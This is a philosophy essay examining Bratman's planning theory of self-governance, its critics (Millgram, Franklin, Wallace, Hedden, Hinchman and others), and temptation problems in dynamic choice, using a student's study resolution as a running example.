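Some of these ties are continuities, in which an attitude lasts, as a liking for tea can last forty years without referring to the past or future. A review of *Structures of Agency* explains that Bratman gives more importance to connections that involve reference across time. When the student remembers her first day at university, her memory refers to an experience she had. When she intends in September to study through the winter, she refers forward to her own later actions, and in January she understands those actions as carrying out her September decision. Self-governing policies create such connections over long periods, and because they concern her reasons, they affect many of her other decisions.

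Bratman concludes that some of a person's policies have a special claim to speak for her, because they help to make her one agent over time and concern which of her desires should count. On his account, if she has a policy of giving her ambition weight as a reason, she identifies with that ambition. If she also wants what the ambition aims at, she values that aim.

Bratman's account is meant to stop the regress that troubled Frankfurt. Bratman agrees with Watson that a second-order desire has no authority of its own. But a self-governing policy doesn't need a further policy behind it, because its authority comes from its role in holding the person's life together. Bratman adds that such policies are reflexive, meaning that they support their own use in deliberation. Reflexivity alone would do little to establish authority, since a craving could also come with a wish that it continue. But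 combined with the policies' role in the person's life, it lets the theory avoid positing a separate self, a "little person in the head," who reviews the policies and approves them.

Watson had also objected that people usually think about what is worth doing and seldom about their own desires. Bratman wants his policies to cover both kinds of thinking. A policy against acting from revenge would exclude reasoning that starts from "I desire revenge" and reasoning that starts from "revenge is a justifying consideration." The review of *Structures of Agency* questions this, because the two premises refer to different things. The student may never think about her desire for television, only that tonight's film is a masterpiece. The simplest solution is for her policy to cover whatever she may appeal to, so that on a weekday evening a film's quality gets no more weight than her wish to see it.

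### Why satisfaction is still necessary

A person's self-governing policies may conflict. Suppose a student has long given priority to her ambition in the evenings, but has also long given priority to rest. Both policies connect her past with her future, so that role can't determine which one speaks for her. Bratman therefore keeps Frankfurt's requirement of satisfaction but defines it differently. Frankfurt considers a person satisfied with an attitude when she has no inclination to change it, while Bratman considers her satisfied with a self-governing policy when none of her other self-governing policies conflicts with it. On Bratman's definition, a passing wish to be rid of the policy doesn't make her dissatisfied with it.

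The change helps with the case of the depressed student. She has no inclination to stop watching television, but that doesn't show that she stands for watching it, because she has never adopted a policy in its favor. If she has not given up her old policy of studying, that policy may still represent her better than the evenings she spends watching television.

Millgram suggests that satisfaction should also require that a person's policies not undermine each other. Policies can undermine each other even when they don't require different actions. He imagines someone who has a policy of ignoring gossip and another policy that he picked up from gossip. Both policies may lead him to do the same thing today, but the first gives him a reason to distrust the second.

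Bratman allows that an ideal, such as good citizenship, might play a similar role to a self-governing policy by giving some desires weight and discounting others. He offers a model of how a person could govern herself and doesn't claim that policies are the only possible basis of self-governance. This limits how much some of the objections can show.

### Can identity over time explain identification?

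In *Bratman on Identity over Time and Identification at a Time* (2016), Franklin disputes the inference that an attitude speaks for a person because it helps connect her life over time. He argues that an unwilling addict's desire for cocaine also creates these Lockean ties, since desires by nature lead to other states and to action. If creating such ties were sufficient for authority, the desire would speak for the addict, even though he is alienated from it.

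Bratman can answer that a craving needn't refer to any other time. Tonight's craving may resemble last night's and have the same cause without following through on it. This distinguishes the student's policy from an ordinary craving, but addicts make plans too. Hinchman argues in *What on Earth Was I Thinking* (2017) that "an unwilling but planning addict" could have stable intentions that don't amount to agency of his own. He might put money aside every payday, meet his dealer on Fridays, and keep track of the excuses he has given his family. His plans would refer to each other across months, just as the student's do.

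The addict's plans still differ from a self-governing policy, because they are about how to get the drug, whereas the policy is about what to treat as a reason. He may organize his week around the craving, as people organize their lives around a chronic illness, without thinking that it deserves any weight. If he has a policy of giving it weight and another of refusing to, he isn't satisfied with either. So Bratman can give the right verdict about this addict, but that verdict depends much more on what the policies are about and whether they conflict than on ties across time. To that extent, Franklin seems to be right.

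Millgram finds the same gap in the argument. He observes that the police may hold a state together without being entitled to speak for it. He also imagines spending his summers developing a policy for a fortune he never expects to have. Under this policy, an embarrassing title for a donation would be a strong reason to make it. He has kept up the fantasy for years, it conflicts with none of his other policies, and he would probably act on it out of inertia if the money arrived, but it still doesn't speak for him. One could reply that a daydream is not a policy in Bratman's sense, because Millgram makes no preparations to carry it out and rules nothing out because of it. This reply again relies on the role of policies in deliberation.

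Franklin also argues that requiring satisfaction excludes too much. He describes Kevin, who is torn over whether to devote his summer to philosophy or to his family. In a moment of awakening, Kevin judges that it would be best to devote it to his family, and decides to do so. Franklin considers this decision fully Kevin's own, even though it wasn't based on a policy with which he was already satisfied. We can't say that Kevin identifies with his desire by making the decision, because the theory is supposed to explain what made the decision his.

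Bratman's best response is to relax the condition. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, he requires only that a standpoint be "sufficiently coherent" to make clear where the agent stands on the question. Kevin's standpoint might meet this requirement once he has made his judgment, even if he has not yet revised his old policies to match. But then his judgment largely establishes where he stands, which his policies were supposed to do.

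### Policies adopted against one's judgment

In *Reasons, Policies, and the Real Self* (2014), R. Jay Wallace objects that people can adopt policies that they themselves think mistaken. Suppose the student's father wants her to become an accountant. Worn down by years of argument, she adopts a policy of giving his wishes decisive weight when she chooses her courses, although she believes they deserve very little. The policy lasts, it connects her choices from year to year, and she has no policy that opposes it. It therefore speaks for her on Bratman's original conditions, but it seems more accurate to say that she has given in.

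The review of *Structures of Agency* notes that Bratman does not give authority to just any intention, partly because people can intend things against their better judgment and feel alienated from what they then do. But a policy is a kind of intention, so appealing to policies instead cannot remove the problem.

Bratman argues that a person's judgments about what is good often leave her choice open. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. He could recognize the value of both and still have to decide which would guide him. The same is true of more ordinary choices, such as whether to give music a central place in one's life. If only value judgments could speak for a person, such decisions could not, although they account for much of what is distinctive about her.

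This explains how policies can go beyond a person's judgments, but Wallace's objection concerns policies that conflict with them. Bratman can accept much of that objection. He says in his 2017 essay that we normally regard acting against one's present evaluation as a breakdown in self-governance. The student who defers to her father therefore has no clear standpoint on her courses, and neither her policy nor her judgment governs what she does. This concession limits a policy's authority to cases where it fits well enough with what the person thinks worthwhile.

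Some conflicts with judgment seem reasonable, however. The review mentions a parent who believes that the welfare of two other children matters more, objectively, than his own child's, but who gives his own child more weight when deciding what to do. Few people would call him divided or irrational. We could say that he also judges it appropriate for parents to be partial, in which case his policy and his judgments agree. The review expresses doubt that Bratman has explained why such a policy is rational, and this explanation comes from the parent's judgment about what parents should do, not from a policy.

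Millgram raises a related worry about the choices that judgment leaves open. If the student's values don't tell her which policy to adopt, she seems to adopt one because it is convenient to have some policy. But Bratman requires that she not hold a policy merely because holding it is useful, as she would if someone paid her to. Millgram compares her to professors who vote to ignore a candidate's strengths in one field. They go along with the decision but don't believe those strengths are irrelevant. The comparison seems too harsh for most cases. Someone who could happily have chosen either music or medicine, and who settled on medicine, needn't be pretending when she treats her patients' needs as decisive.

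### Should a life be so unified?

Millgram's main objection would remain even if these details were in order. He thinks Bratman, like most philosophers of agency, exaggerates how unified people are and how unified they should be. Children pick up policies from parents, friends and television, and there is no reason to expect these policies to be consistent. If they are not, few will meet the condition of satisfaction. If a child sorts them out as she grows up, she has no consistent policies to guide her at first, so we need to know what makes the sorting her own. Inner conflict may also be useful, as the Romantics believed, because people who are entirely at peace with themselves have little reason to mature.

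Millgram's alternative starts from the observation that a single person can master several environments in one lifetime, while other species adapt to one over many generations. She might be a philosopher for ten years, then a journalist and then a consultant. Each role has its own standards and its own criteria for what counts as a good reason. Millgram accepts that Bratman's policies are suitable guides within such a stable role. He objects that they give no guidance on how to leave it, and that people often leave because of something they could not have foreseen.

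He asks us to imagine a Jewish professor of philosophy in Germany in the 1930s. The professor's policies are to trust the advice of his doctoral supervisor, to ignore outlandish rumors, and to keep politics out of decisions about his career. To survive, he has to abandon all of them at once. If he does so and leaves the country, he is thinking for himself, perhaps more than he ever has. But none of his policies told him to leave, so the theory cannot explain what makes this decision his.

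Bratman has said that self-governing policies can be rationally revised. The professor could use some of his policies to criticize others until he had replaced them all, one at a time. He might also have a very general policy of rethinking everything in an emergency. Millgram replies that people's existing standards don't always let them recognize an emergency, and that nobody can properly think through in advance situations they can't imagine. Even if there is a suitable policy for every possible situation, there may be no single policy that suits them all.

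The hierarchy of plans helps with less extreme cases. If the professor has always put his children's safety first, he can drop everything beneath that commitment and still act from something he has long stood for. Millgram's argument needs a change that reaches the top of the hierarchy. Such changes are rarer than changes of job, but they do occur, and Bratman calls Millgram's paper a "deep challenge." Since Bratman never claimed that policies are the only source of self-governance, he can concede that the professor governs himself in some other way. His theory would then explain self-governance during the stable periods of a life, but not during the transitions between them. The student is in a stable period, at least while she is taking her degree.

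Millgram also points out that people most need to distinguish what is really theirs when they are changing. Someone who has just changed her ways will often catch herself acting on the old ones and think, "That's not my policy anymore." Her old and new policies then conflict, so by Bratman's definition she isn't satisfied with either. Bratman could reply that she has already given up the old policy and is struggling only with a habit. That is plausible if she made a definite decision, but less so if she changed gradually and can't say when the old policy ended.

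### A reason on every occasion?

Even if policies speak for the student, she may ask why she should comply with the norms of planning on a particular day. Suppose she intends to take the June exam and knows that she must register by Friday, but hasn't done so. Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny argue that the norm of means-end coherence adds nothing to her reasons. If the exam is worth taking, she already has a reason to register, and if it isn't, her intention to take it doesn't create one. Kolodny suggests that caring about coherence for its own sake would be caring about "psychic tidiness."

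The argument from limited time and information shows that people do better if they are generally disposed to plan coherently, but it doesn't establish whether a particular lapse is a mistake. Bratman accepts in *Rational Planning Agency* that the appeal to the practical benefits of planning needs supplementing here. In *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance* (2009), he argues that the value of governing oneself normally provides a further reason to plan coherently in the particular case. To govern herself, the student must act from her standpoint. But while she intends to take the exam and refuses to register for it, she has no clear standpoint on whether she is taking it. She therefore has a reason to make her plans coherent. She could do this by giving up the exam, so the argument doesn't imply that a foolish intention creates a reason to carry it out.

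Shemmer (2025) argues in *Synchronic Plan Rationality* that self-governance can't give people a reason to follow the norms on every occasion, only general reasons to be coherent planners. Shemmer thinks these general reasons are enough to show that plans have a central role in deliberation. Shemmer seems right about small matters. If the student means to buy milk on the way home and also means to take a route that passes no shop, she has made a mistake, but it would be odd to say she had lost control of her life.

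In his review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Millgram doubts that people care about self-governance as much as Bratman's argument needs. Bratman calls it an entrenched but contingent end, meaning people could lack it. Millgram points out that people take jobs that put them at the mercy of their employers, have children who upset all their plans, and rearrange their days by phone from one minute to the next. This evidence is mixed, since raising a child is also one of the longest plans most people carry out. Millgram has a better argument about a battalion commander who acts on orders. If the commander intends to advance but makes no arrangements for doing so, he makes the same kind of mistake as the student who doesn't register. But the commander is not governing himself, so a failure of self-governance can't explain both mistakes.

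A more ordinary explanation of both is that people who ignore the means to their ends usually fail to achieve them. That gives the student a good reason to be someone who keeps her plans in order. But it leaves open whether, on a Tuesday when she would rather watch television, her resolution to study gives her any reason to study beyond the value of studying itself.

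## Is a person over time a committee or a single agent?

Whether the student's resolution gives her a reason to study on Tuesday evening depends partly on who made it. If her time-slices are like members of a committee, a member who has since left made it, and she can fairly ask why that member's decision should bind her. If she is a single agent, she made it herself, and she can either carry it out or change her mind.

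### One body and one life

Much of the committee picture's appeal comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that a person's existence over time involves nothing more than a brain, a body and a series of connected physical and mental events. He compared persons to nations, which exist but consist only of citizens living together in certain ways on their territory. If he is right, no deeper fact makes the student the same person as the graduate who will later have her body, and it isn't obvious why she should treat that graduate's wants as her own.

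Christine Korsgaard (1989), in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, accepts this for the sake of argument but denies that it settles how people should think of themselves when they act. She starts with unity at a single moment. If the two halves of your brain disagreed about what to do and each sent its own orders to your limbs, your body would try to do two things at once and manage neither. So a person has to act as one agent at any given moment, because she has only one body. A person also thinks of herself as choosing among her desires, not as waiting to see which one moves her to act. She may count a desire's strength as a reason to act on it, but then she is applying a principle of choice that she regards as her own.

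The argument from the body doesn't extend to longer periods. The student's morning and evening selves never have to move the same arm at the same time, and Korsgaard accepts that one lasting body could house a series of agents. She relies instead on what people choose to do. A degree, a friendship or a career takes years, so anyone who pursues one must count on continuing it later. Korsgaard concludes, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead," which reverses the usual assumption that people lead one life because they are one person. She applies this reasoning to Thomas Nagel's fantasy of a society that copies everyone over thirty into new matter once a year. Someone copied this way could still carry out plans and keep up friendships, so Korsgaard would count the whole series as one person.

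Korsgaard thinks it is misleading to describe all this as cooperation among successive selves who need each other's help, because that assumes the present self has reasons that are independent of later selves. When the student opens her textbook in October, she does it for a degree she will not have for years. Without the concerns that refer to other times, her present self would have little left to want.

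This challenges aggregation as well as bargaining, since the aggregator assumes that each slice has preferences of its own. The student's morning rating of 8 for study expresses a wish to continue a project that spans all the slices. Her evening rating of 7 for television doesn't depend on such a project, since wanting to relax is about as close to a purely present want as people get. Korsgaard's point therefore fits long projects better than passing wants like the one that causes the student's trouble.

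Korsgaard compares a person to a state rather than a nation. People with a shared history form a nation, but they become a state only when they adopt a way of resolving conflicts and give some decisions authority over everyone. States hold votes, however, and someone who always followed Pettigrew's weighted average would also have a settled procedure for resolving her conflicts. The argument therefore shows that a person needs some procedure, but not that it should consist of plans.

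### Acting together with oneself

Members of a committee can also strike deals. The philosopher Edward McClennen looks for a theory of fair bargains between a person's selves at different times. For example, the student's Tuesday morning self might do the laundry to free up the evening, and her evening self would study in return. Bratman objects that the morning self will have done the laundry and be gone by the time the evening self acts, so it can't respond if the evening self breaks the deal. Bargaining requires each party to be able to react to what the other does.

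The objection seems right, but it doesn't apply to aggregation. Pettigrew also thinks of a person as a collective, but in his account the deciding self chooses on behalf of the absent selves, giving weight to what they value, without negotiating with them. An executor can do this for the dead, and expectant parents can do it for their child. Likewise, the evening self can give weight to the morning self's preferences even though the morning is over.

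Bratman's own proposal treats a person over time as a single agent but draws on his theory of how several people act together. He thinks that, in basic cases, people share an intention when they meet five conditions, and that a person who carries out a plan over time meets close counterparts of them. For example, two friends might intend to study chapter four together on Tuesday evening. The single-person counterpart is a student who plans on Tuesday morning to study it alone that evening, and then does.

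| Condition | The two friends | The student alone |
|---|---|---|
| Interlocking intentions | Each intends that they study together partly by way of the other's intention to do so | In the morning she intends to study by way of the intention she will still have that evening; in the evening she intends to follow through on the morning's intention |
| Responsiveness and meshing plans | Each adapts to the other, so one brings the textbook and the other brings past exam papers | In the morning she packs the textbook and picks a chapter, expecting to build on this later; in the evening she starts from those choices |
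| Interdependence | Each correctly believes that neither would keep her intention if the other gave hers up | In the morning she would not intend to study if she expected to have dropped the idea by evening; in the evening she may know that she would not be studying if she had not decided to earlier |
| Expected success | Each believes that they will study if both keep their intentions | At both times she believes that she will study if her intention lasts |
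| Openness | All of this is out in the open between them | At both times she can know all of this about herself |

The parallel is only partial. Friends can influence each other, whereas a student in the evening can't change what she did that morning. In the morning she can only anticipate what she will do later. Bratman notes that in some joint projects, influence also goes only one way. The masons who finish a cathedral can't affect the generation that laid its foundations, but the generations still build it together.

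Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, argues that the capacity to organize one's own activities over time, with some further elements, is enough to explain how small groups act together. He therefore explains groups in terms of individuals, whereas the committee comparison likens an individual to a group.

Bratman uses the parallel with shared agency to fill a gap in an earlier argument. He had reasoned that plans have the function of settling questions, so a person who governs herself over time lets her plans settle them. But a critic could say that plans have this function only while the person judges that there is a strong case for them. The parallel is supposed to explain why continuing a plan matters to people even when the case is weaker. It explains well what the continuity consists of, but it is less clear why the continuity matters, because people can also act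 together on something pointless. The parallel is also imperfect because if one of the two friends drops out, the other is left sitting in the library, but if the student drops her plan, her morning self is no longer there to be let down and only her later selves can mind.

### Changing one's mind about the Free French

The issue can arise without temptation, as in Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. Suppose he decides on Monday to stay, then reconsiders on Thursday and decides to fight. Each decision rests on a value he holds, and he doesn't think the other value outweighs it. Bratman concludes that the man governs himself on both days, but less fully over the week, because his Thursday decision doesn't continue his Monday plan. Bratman calls this switching "shuffling."

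He describes it as a matter of degree. The young man may have kept a more general plan all along, such as giving due regard to his loyalties. But he could have kept both that plan and his more specific one by staying with his mother, so he still loses something by switching. Continuity alone isn't enough. Ulysses carried out his plan to sail past the Sirens by having himself tied to the mast, but he was not governing himself while they sang.

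We can test whether a tally of preferences would detect the young man's problem by comparing two ways things could go if he reconsiders every week for six weeks.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches every week | Mother | Fight | Mother | Fight | Mother | Fight |
| Changes once | Mother | Mother | Mother | Fight | Fight | Fight |

Each history contains three votes for his mother and three for fighting, so an equally weighted count, which ignores order, produces a tie in both. Yet in the second history he helps his mother for three weeks and then joins up, while in the first he may spend six weeks packing and unpacking. Giving more weight to recent weeks would break the ties, but it wouldn't account for how often he switched.

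Pettigrew's rule does better here, because its utilities apply to whole outcomes. Suppose that every week the young man assigns a utility of 10 to staying throughout, 10 to fighting throughout, and 2 to going back and forth and helping nobody. The weighted average for going back and forth is then 2 whatever the weights, so under the rule he should avoid it. The rule counts against switching only when switching does harm. It permits a single harmless switch, as when he changes his mind on Thursday before he has told anyone about Monday's decision. On Bratman's theory, even this is some loss of self-governance. If so, the loss is too small to count against the rule.

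Scoring the options creates another problem. If staying and fighting both score 10, any small advantage should decide between them. A better pair of boots might raise fighting to 10.1, but the young man would think it absurd to choose on that basis. Philosophers call such options non-comparable because neither is better, and a slight improvement to one doesn't make it better than the other. An aggregator could represent this by giving each slice several utility functions instead of one, but then the calculation often doesn't settle which option to choose.

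A decision can settle what adding up preferences leaves open. Two young men may have the same preferences on Thursday even though only one of them decided on Monday to stay. Their tables of utilities may be identical, but only the man who decided has a plan to continue. This counts against aggregation itself, because no choice of weights can add a fact that is missing from the preferences. The aggregator could include a preference for keeping decisions, but she would then have to know what each man had decided.

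Even so, his earlier decision may not settle the choice. Bratman points out that two non-comparable options may remain non-comparable after we add a further consideration in favor of one. The young man might care about carrying out his plans and still be able to leave without acting against where he stands.

### Rationality one slice at a time

The philosopher Brian Hedden denies that rationality requires a person to keep her life connected in this way. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, which deals with belief, he defends two theses. Synchronicity holds that the attitudes a person ought to have at a time don't directly depend on her attitudes at other times. Impartiality holds that her beliefs about her own attitudes at other times should play the same role in her thinking as her beliefs about other people's attitudes. His later book extends the first thesis to "all requirements of rationality,"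 as Lenman quotes it in *Reasons without Humans*.

Hedden's first argument uses a puzzle about personal identity. A machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body, and creates exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the woman. But Hedden says we only need to know the Los Angeles duplicate's evidence to work out what she should believe. His other argument is that being rational means thinking and acting sensibly given one's perspective, and a person's perspective consists of her present mental state. Her past states matter only through the traces they have left in it.

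These arguments are more persuasive about belief than about plans. Evidence bears on the truth no matter who collected it, so identity is plausibly irrelevant to belief. But an intention to study is an intention about what *I* will do, and the duplicate in Los Angeles would have to decide which of the New York woman's appointments were now hers to keep.

*Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (Hedden 2013) addresses action directly, adapting Parfit's case of a Russian nobleman. At 20 he is a fervent leftist, but he knows that he will be an equally fervent rightist in middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. At 20 he can sign a binding contract to give $50,000 of it to the left, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to the right. If he does both, the donations cancel out. Hedden gives only the order of the man's preferences, and the following utilities are consistent with that order.

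| Outcome | Utility at 20 | Utility at 60 | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives to the left only | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Gives to neither side | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Gives to both sides | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gives to the right only | 0 | 10 | 5 |

At 20, the nobleman does better by signing, whatever he will do later, since 10 beats 6 and 3 beats 0. At 60, he does better by giving to the right, whatever he did earlier. So he gives twice and ends up with an outcome he rates at 3, when he could have kept the money and had one he rates at 6. Hedden compares this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Hedden argues that the nobleman need not have been irrational at either age, because what a person rationally ought to do depends on the decisions she can make now, and at 20 the nobleman could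 not decide what he would do at 60. If he had known at 20 that he could bind his later self, he would have been irrational not to.

Aggregation handles this case well. If the nobleman weights his two selves equally at both ages, he does better by not giving, whatever he does at the other age (6 against 5, or 5 against 3), so he keeps his money without a plan. But if he puts three-quarters of the weight on whichever self is deciding, he again gives at both ages. A plan to keep out of politics would also save the money, if he still followed it at 60.

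Hedden's view conflicts with aggregation as much as with planning. If a person's attitudes at other times have no direct bearing on what she rationally ought to do, then neither the student's September resolution nor Tuesday morning's preference directly affects what the student rationally ought to do that evening. Pettigrew could accept this and still give a person's other selves weight, because his reasons for doing so are mostly moral.

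Hedden still has to explain why some changes of mind look foolish. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book, *Reasons without Persons*, discusses a student called Capricious Carrie, who wants to be a doctor one day, a journalist the next and then a biologist. At this rate she will never complete a degree. As the reviewer understands Hedden, Carrie is irrational at each moment because her unsettled desires don't fit her goal of graduating. The reviewer replies that her desires are settled at each moment. On Tuesday, for example, she definitely wants to major in philosophy, which is a good way to get a degree. The failure appears only when we look at several days together. The reviewer is willing to say that Carrie lacks decisiveness rather than rationality, though that would still be bad for someone who wanted to graduate.

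Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, argues that some changes of mind seem irrational because we want to tell flattering but plausible stories about ourselves. Suppose a game show lets you choose between a beach holiday and a ski holiday, each in its own box. You put a $50 voucher in the box with the beach holiday, then change your mind and take the ski holiday without the voucher. In a second game, a die determines which box holds which prize. You put the voucher in the box that probably holds your favorite prize, but the prize turns out to be in the other one. Either way you miss out on $50, but only the first choice seems foolish. Doody's explanation is that you could have hidden your change of mind in the first game by taking the beach holiday, whereas no choice in the second game would have hidden your bad luck.

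This may well explain why people feel silly on game shows. It is less convincing about Carrie or the young man, since Carrie would have wasted four years even if nobody saw her transcript.

*Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) raises a different objection, that rationality includes at least one norm that spans time, which is to fill in the details of one's partial plans. The student who resolved in September to study in the evenings would violate this norm if she never chose a book. Hedden could say that the student's present intention already requires her to choose one. In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, Hedden answers a related challenge about reasoning by allowing that there may be requirements on processes that take time, so long as they derive from more fundamental requirements that apply at single moments.

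### Does self-governance over time support any norm?

Someone can reject Hedden's theses and still doubt Bratman's argument. In *On self-governance over time*, Tenenbaum (2021) grants that the value of self-governance supports coherence among a person's intentions at one time, but doubts that any notion of self-governance over time can support norms of stability in the same way.

The two cases seem different because the student who won't register for her exam has no clear standpoint on taking it, whereas the young man has a clear standpoint on Monday and another on Thursday. Bratman therefore needs more than the idea of having a standpoint, and he appeals to a concern that planning agents normally have for governing themselves over time. In his replies to critics, he argues that this need not lead to unacceptable "bootstrapping," in which a decision would create a reason for itself merely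 because someone had made it. But a young man who didn't care about self-governance over time would lack this reason to stay, though he might have reasons that don't come from the plan itself, such as his mother's reliance on him.

Nefsky and Tenenbaum, in *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, question a different argument for such norms. At breakfast you decide to have an avocado burrito for lunch, and at noon you order one without thinking about it again. Some philosophers worry that your earlier self is then giving orders to your later self. David Velleman and Sarah Paul respond that a decision gives the later self a new reason to comply. Paul suggests that breaking decisions erodes a person's ability to treat them as settling anything. Nefsky and Tenenbaum reply that you would then be eating the burrito partly to protect your powers of agency, even though you chose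 it because it would be delicious. They add that giving someone a reason does not guarantee her autonomy, since a robber who demands your money or your life also gives you a reason.

Their own answer is that nothing needs explaining, because the person who decided at breakfast is the person who eats at noon, and she is acting on her own intention. Likewise, when the student keeps her resolution and opens the book on an ordinary evening, she isn't obeying anybody. This also weakens Pettigrew's argument that ignored selves would have a complaint. If there is one agent throughout, it is unclear who would be complaining, although people do sometimes resent what they did to themselves at 20.

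But seeing the student as a single agent doesn't give her a reason to keep to her plan. If she decides at eight o'clock to give it up, that decision is as much her own as the plan was.

### Trusting an earlier judgment

Hinchman thinks trust connects the earlier and later self. When the student forms an intention in the morning, she invites her evening self to rely on her judgment without working everything out again. She can form the intention only if she can imagine looking back afterward without regretting that she trusted herself. She might be disappointed that chapter four was not on the exam and still think it was sensible to rely on her plan.

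Hinchman denies that this gives her future self a vote or a veto. His example is someone who is about to join a cult that will teach him to hate his parents. He loves them now and plans to spend a week showing them so. He expects to regret that week, but this doesn't undermine his plan. When he imagines looking back, he does so from a perspective that continues his present way of making sense of things, which his actual future self may not share. Regret must also be fair to undermine a plan. An earlier self is not at fault for missing what nobody could have foreseen, and Hinchman dismisses the bitterness of people who in old age condemn everything they did when young.

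Pettigrew could deal with the cult by giving no weight to values the chooser finds abhorrent. In another, less extreme example from Hinchman, someone who thinks suburbs are for sellouts expects to feel differently after having children. Hinchman holds that such expectations needn't constrain what a person can intend now. That may be true of what she can intend, but if she is choosing where to live for the next twenty years, the aggregator seems right to count the parent's preferences too, since the parent will have to live there.

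Trusting a judgment is different from counting votes. If a reliable friend has looked into a question and you haven't, you may reasonably follow her advice even if three uninformed people disagree. Similarly, the student may rely on the judgment she made in September after comparing her job, her finances and her prospects, however many of her selves that evening prefer television. This is a reason not to count preferences at all, whether or not the selves could bargain. It doesn't show that the plan represents her own standpoint, since Hinchman allows that an unwilling addict's plans can be stable in the same way.

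Hinchman, in *Trust and Will*, argues that a person cannot trust an earlier self whom she judges unworthy of trust, but that she need not first establish that her earlier self is trustworthy. If the student had enrolled at two in the morning after an argument with her boss, she would have reason to reconsider the decision. This Tuesday she has found no such fault with it. She would rather watch television, and she has to decide whether that preference is a reason to doubt what she decided in September.

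## Should an earlier resolution prevail over a present preference?

On Tuesday evening, the student faces what decision theorists call a temptation problem. Her preference shifts for a few hours and then shifts back. She could foresee this, and she learns nothing in between that is relevant to the choice. If she studies, she acts against what she prefers at the time, and it is hard to explain within standard decision theory how that could be rational.

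Such a shift doesn't require a mistake about the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes how people and other animals discount distant rewards, so that they can come to prefer a small reward to a larger, later one as the small one gets close. Suppose the student divides the value of each reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Television is worth 5 on Tuesday evening, and having studied is worth 9 a day later. On Tuesday morning, half a day before the choice, television counts for 5 ÷ 1.5 = 3.3 and studying for 9 ÷ 2.5 = 3.6. By evening, television counts for 5 and studying for 9 ÷ 2 = 4.5.

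### One episode, two or none

Johanna Thoma's *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) sets out the problem with a simpler case. Someone wants to watch one episode of a series during her coffee break and then get back to work. Once she has watched it, she will want to watch another. After the second, she will wish she had stopped at one.

| Time | Most preferred | Next | Least preferred |
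|---|---|---|---|
| t₁, start of the break | One episode | None | Two |
| t₂, after one episode | Two | One episode | None |
| t₃, after the break | One episode | None | Two |

At t₁ she either watches nothing or watches one episode. If she watches one, she chooses at t₂ whether to stop or watch a second.

A sophisticated chooser, in the technical sense, predicts her later choices and takes them as given. This viewer predicts that at t₂ she will continue, because she will then prefer two episodes to one. Starting the series would therefore lead her to watch two episodes, and at t₁ she prefers none to two. So she watches nothing, although at all three times she would rather watch one episode than none.

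An agent could get closer to what she wants by paying for something that makes her stop. In Pettigrew's social media example, an app that logs him off gives him his five minutes, minus the cost of the app. But it seems odd that she should have to pay for something she could get free by stopping on her own.

In a vote among the three time-slices, one episode would beat two episodes by 2 to 1 and no episodes by 3 to 0. The difficulty remains, because the only slice that can act at t₂ is the one that lost the vote. An aggregator who tells her to abide by the result and a planning theorist who tells her to keep her resolution are both asking her to act against her present preference, and both need to explain why she should.

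### Choosing the best way to deliberate

The philosopher David Gauthier offered an explanation based on a puzzle from David Hume. Two farmers would both gain from helping each other harvest. One field ripens first, and once its owner has received help, he would do better by giving none in return. His neighbor foresees this and doesn't help, so both harvest alone. If the first farmer were someone who kept his assurances, and his neighbor knew it, both would be better off.

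Gauthier concluded that we should judge ways of deliberating by how well they serve a person, and judge her actions by whether the best way of deliberating recommends them. On his view, as MacIntosh (2022) summarizes it, a rational person never acts on an intention if she expects doing so to leave her life worse than if she had never formed the intention. Otherwise, Gauthier thinks she should follow through, even when another action would suit her better at the time.

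Thoma shows how the test extends to the coffee break. At t₂ the viewer compares stopping now with what she would have done if she had made no resolution. She would have watched nothing, because she would have foreseen going on to the second episode. Even while tempted she prefers one episode to none, so by Gauthier's test she should stop. The argument is attractive because it relies only on preferences she has at t₂. But it compares stopping with watching nothing, which she can no longer do.

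Thoma's own objection is that Gauthier's test is the best procedure by the viewer's preferences at t₁ but not by those at t₂. The farmers want the same things throughout, so we can say which way of deliberating serves them best. But the viewer's preferences change, and if we judge success by them, the standard changes too. By her preferences at t₂, the best way of deliberating about the whole break would lead her to resolve on two episodes and watch both. Gauthier's test doesn't permit this, because at t₁ she prefers none to two.

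Gauthier later pointed out that a tempted person usually still wants to resist similar temptations in the future. At eight o'clock on Tuesday, for example, the student rates studying that night at 3 and watching television at 7, but for each of the next three weekday evenings she rates studying at 8 and television at 5. Studying on all four evenings scores 27 and watching television on all four scores 22, so she has reason to reject a policy of always giving in. But watching television tonight and studying on the other three scores 31, and on Wednesday evening the same calculation will favor another exception. Thoma argues that instrumental rationality, which concerns taking suitable means to one's ends, doesn't require the student to treat similar evenings alike.

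She could rule out the exception if she believed that giving in tonight would lead her to give in every night. Her choice would then be between 27 and 22. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton says a smoker would need to believe both that he will quit for good if he resists this cigarette and that he never will if he doesn't. The second belief is hard to sustain because many people quit only after several attempts. A student who missed one Tuesday in October and still passed her exam would have similar trouble believing that one lapse leads to giving in every time.

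### Cooperation between selves

McClennen, who looks for fair bargains between a person's selves, defends resolute choice, which means adopting the plan one likes best at the outset and then carrying it out. Pettigrew objects that once a plan for her whole life became available, a resolute chooser could never rationally form new preferences and act on them. But McClennen recommends resoluteness only if, at every time, the person considers the result at least as good as what sophisticated choice would have brought. This condition excludes many whole-life plans, but the coffee break meets it because at all three times the viewer prefers one episode to none.

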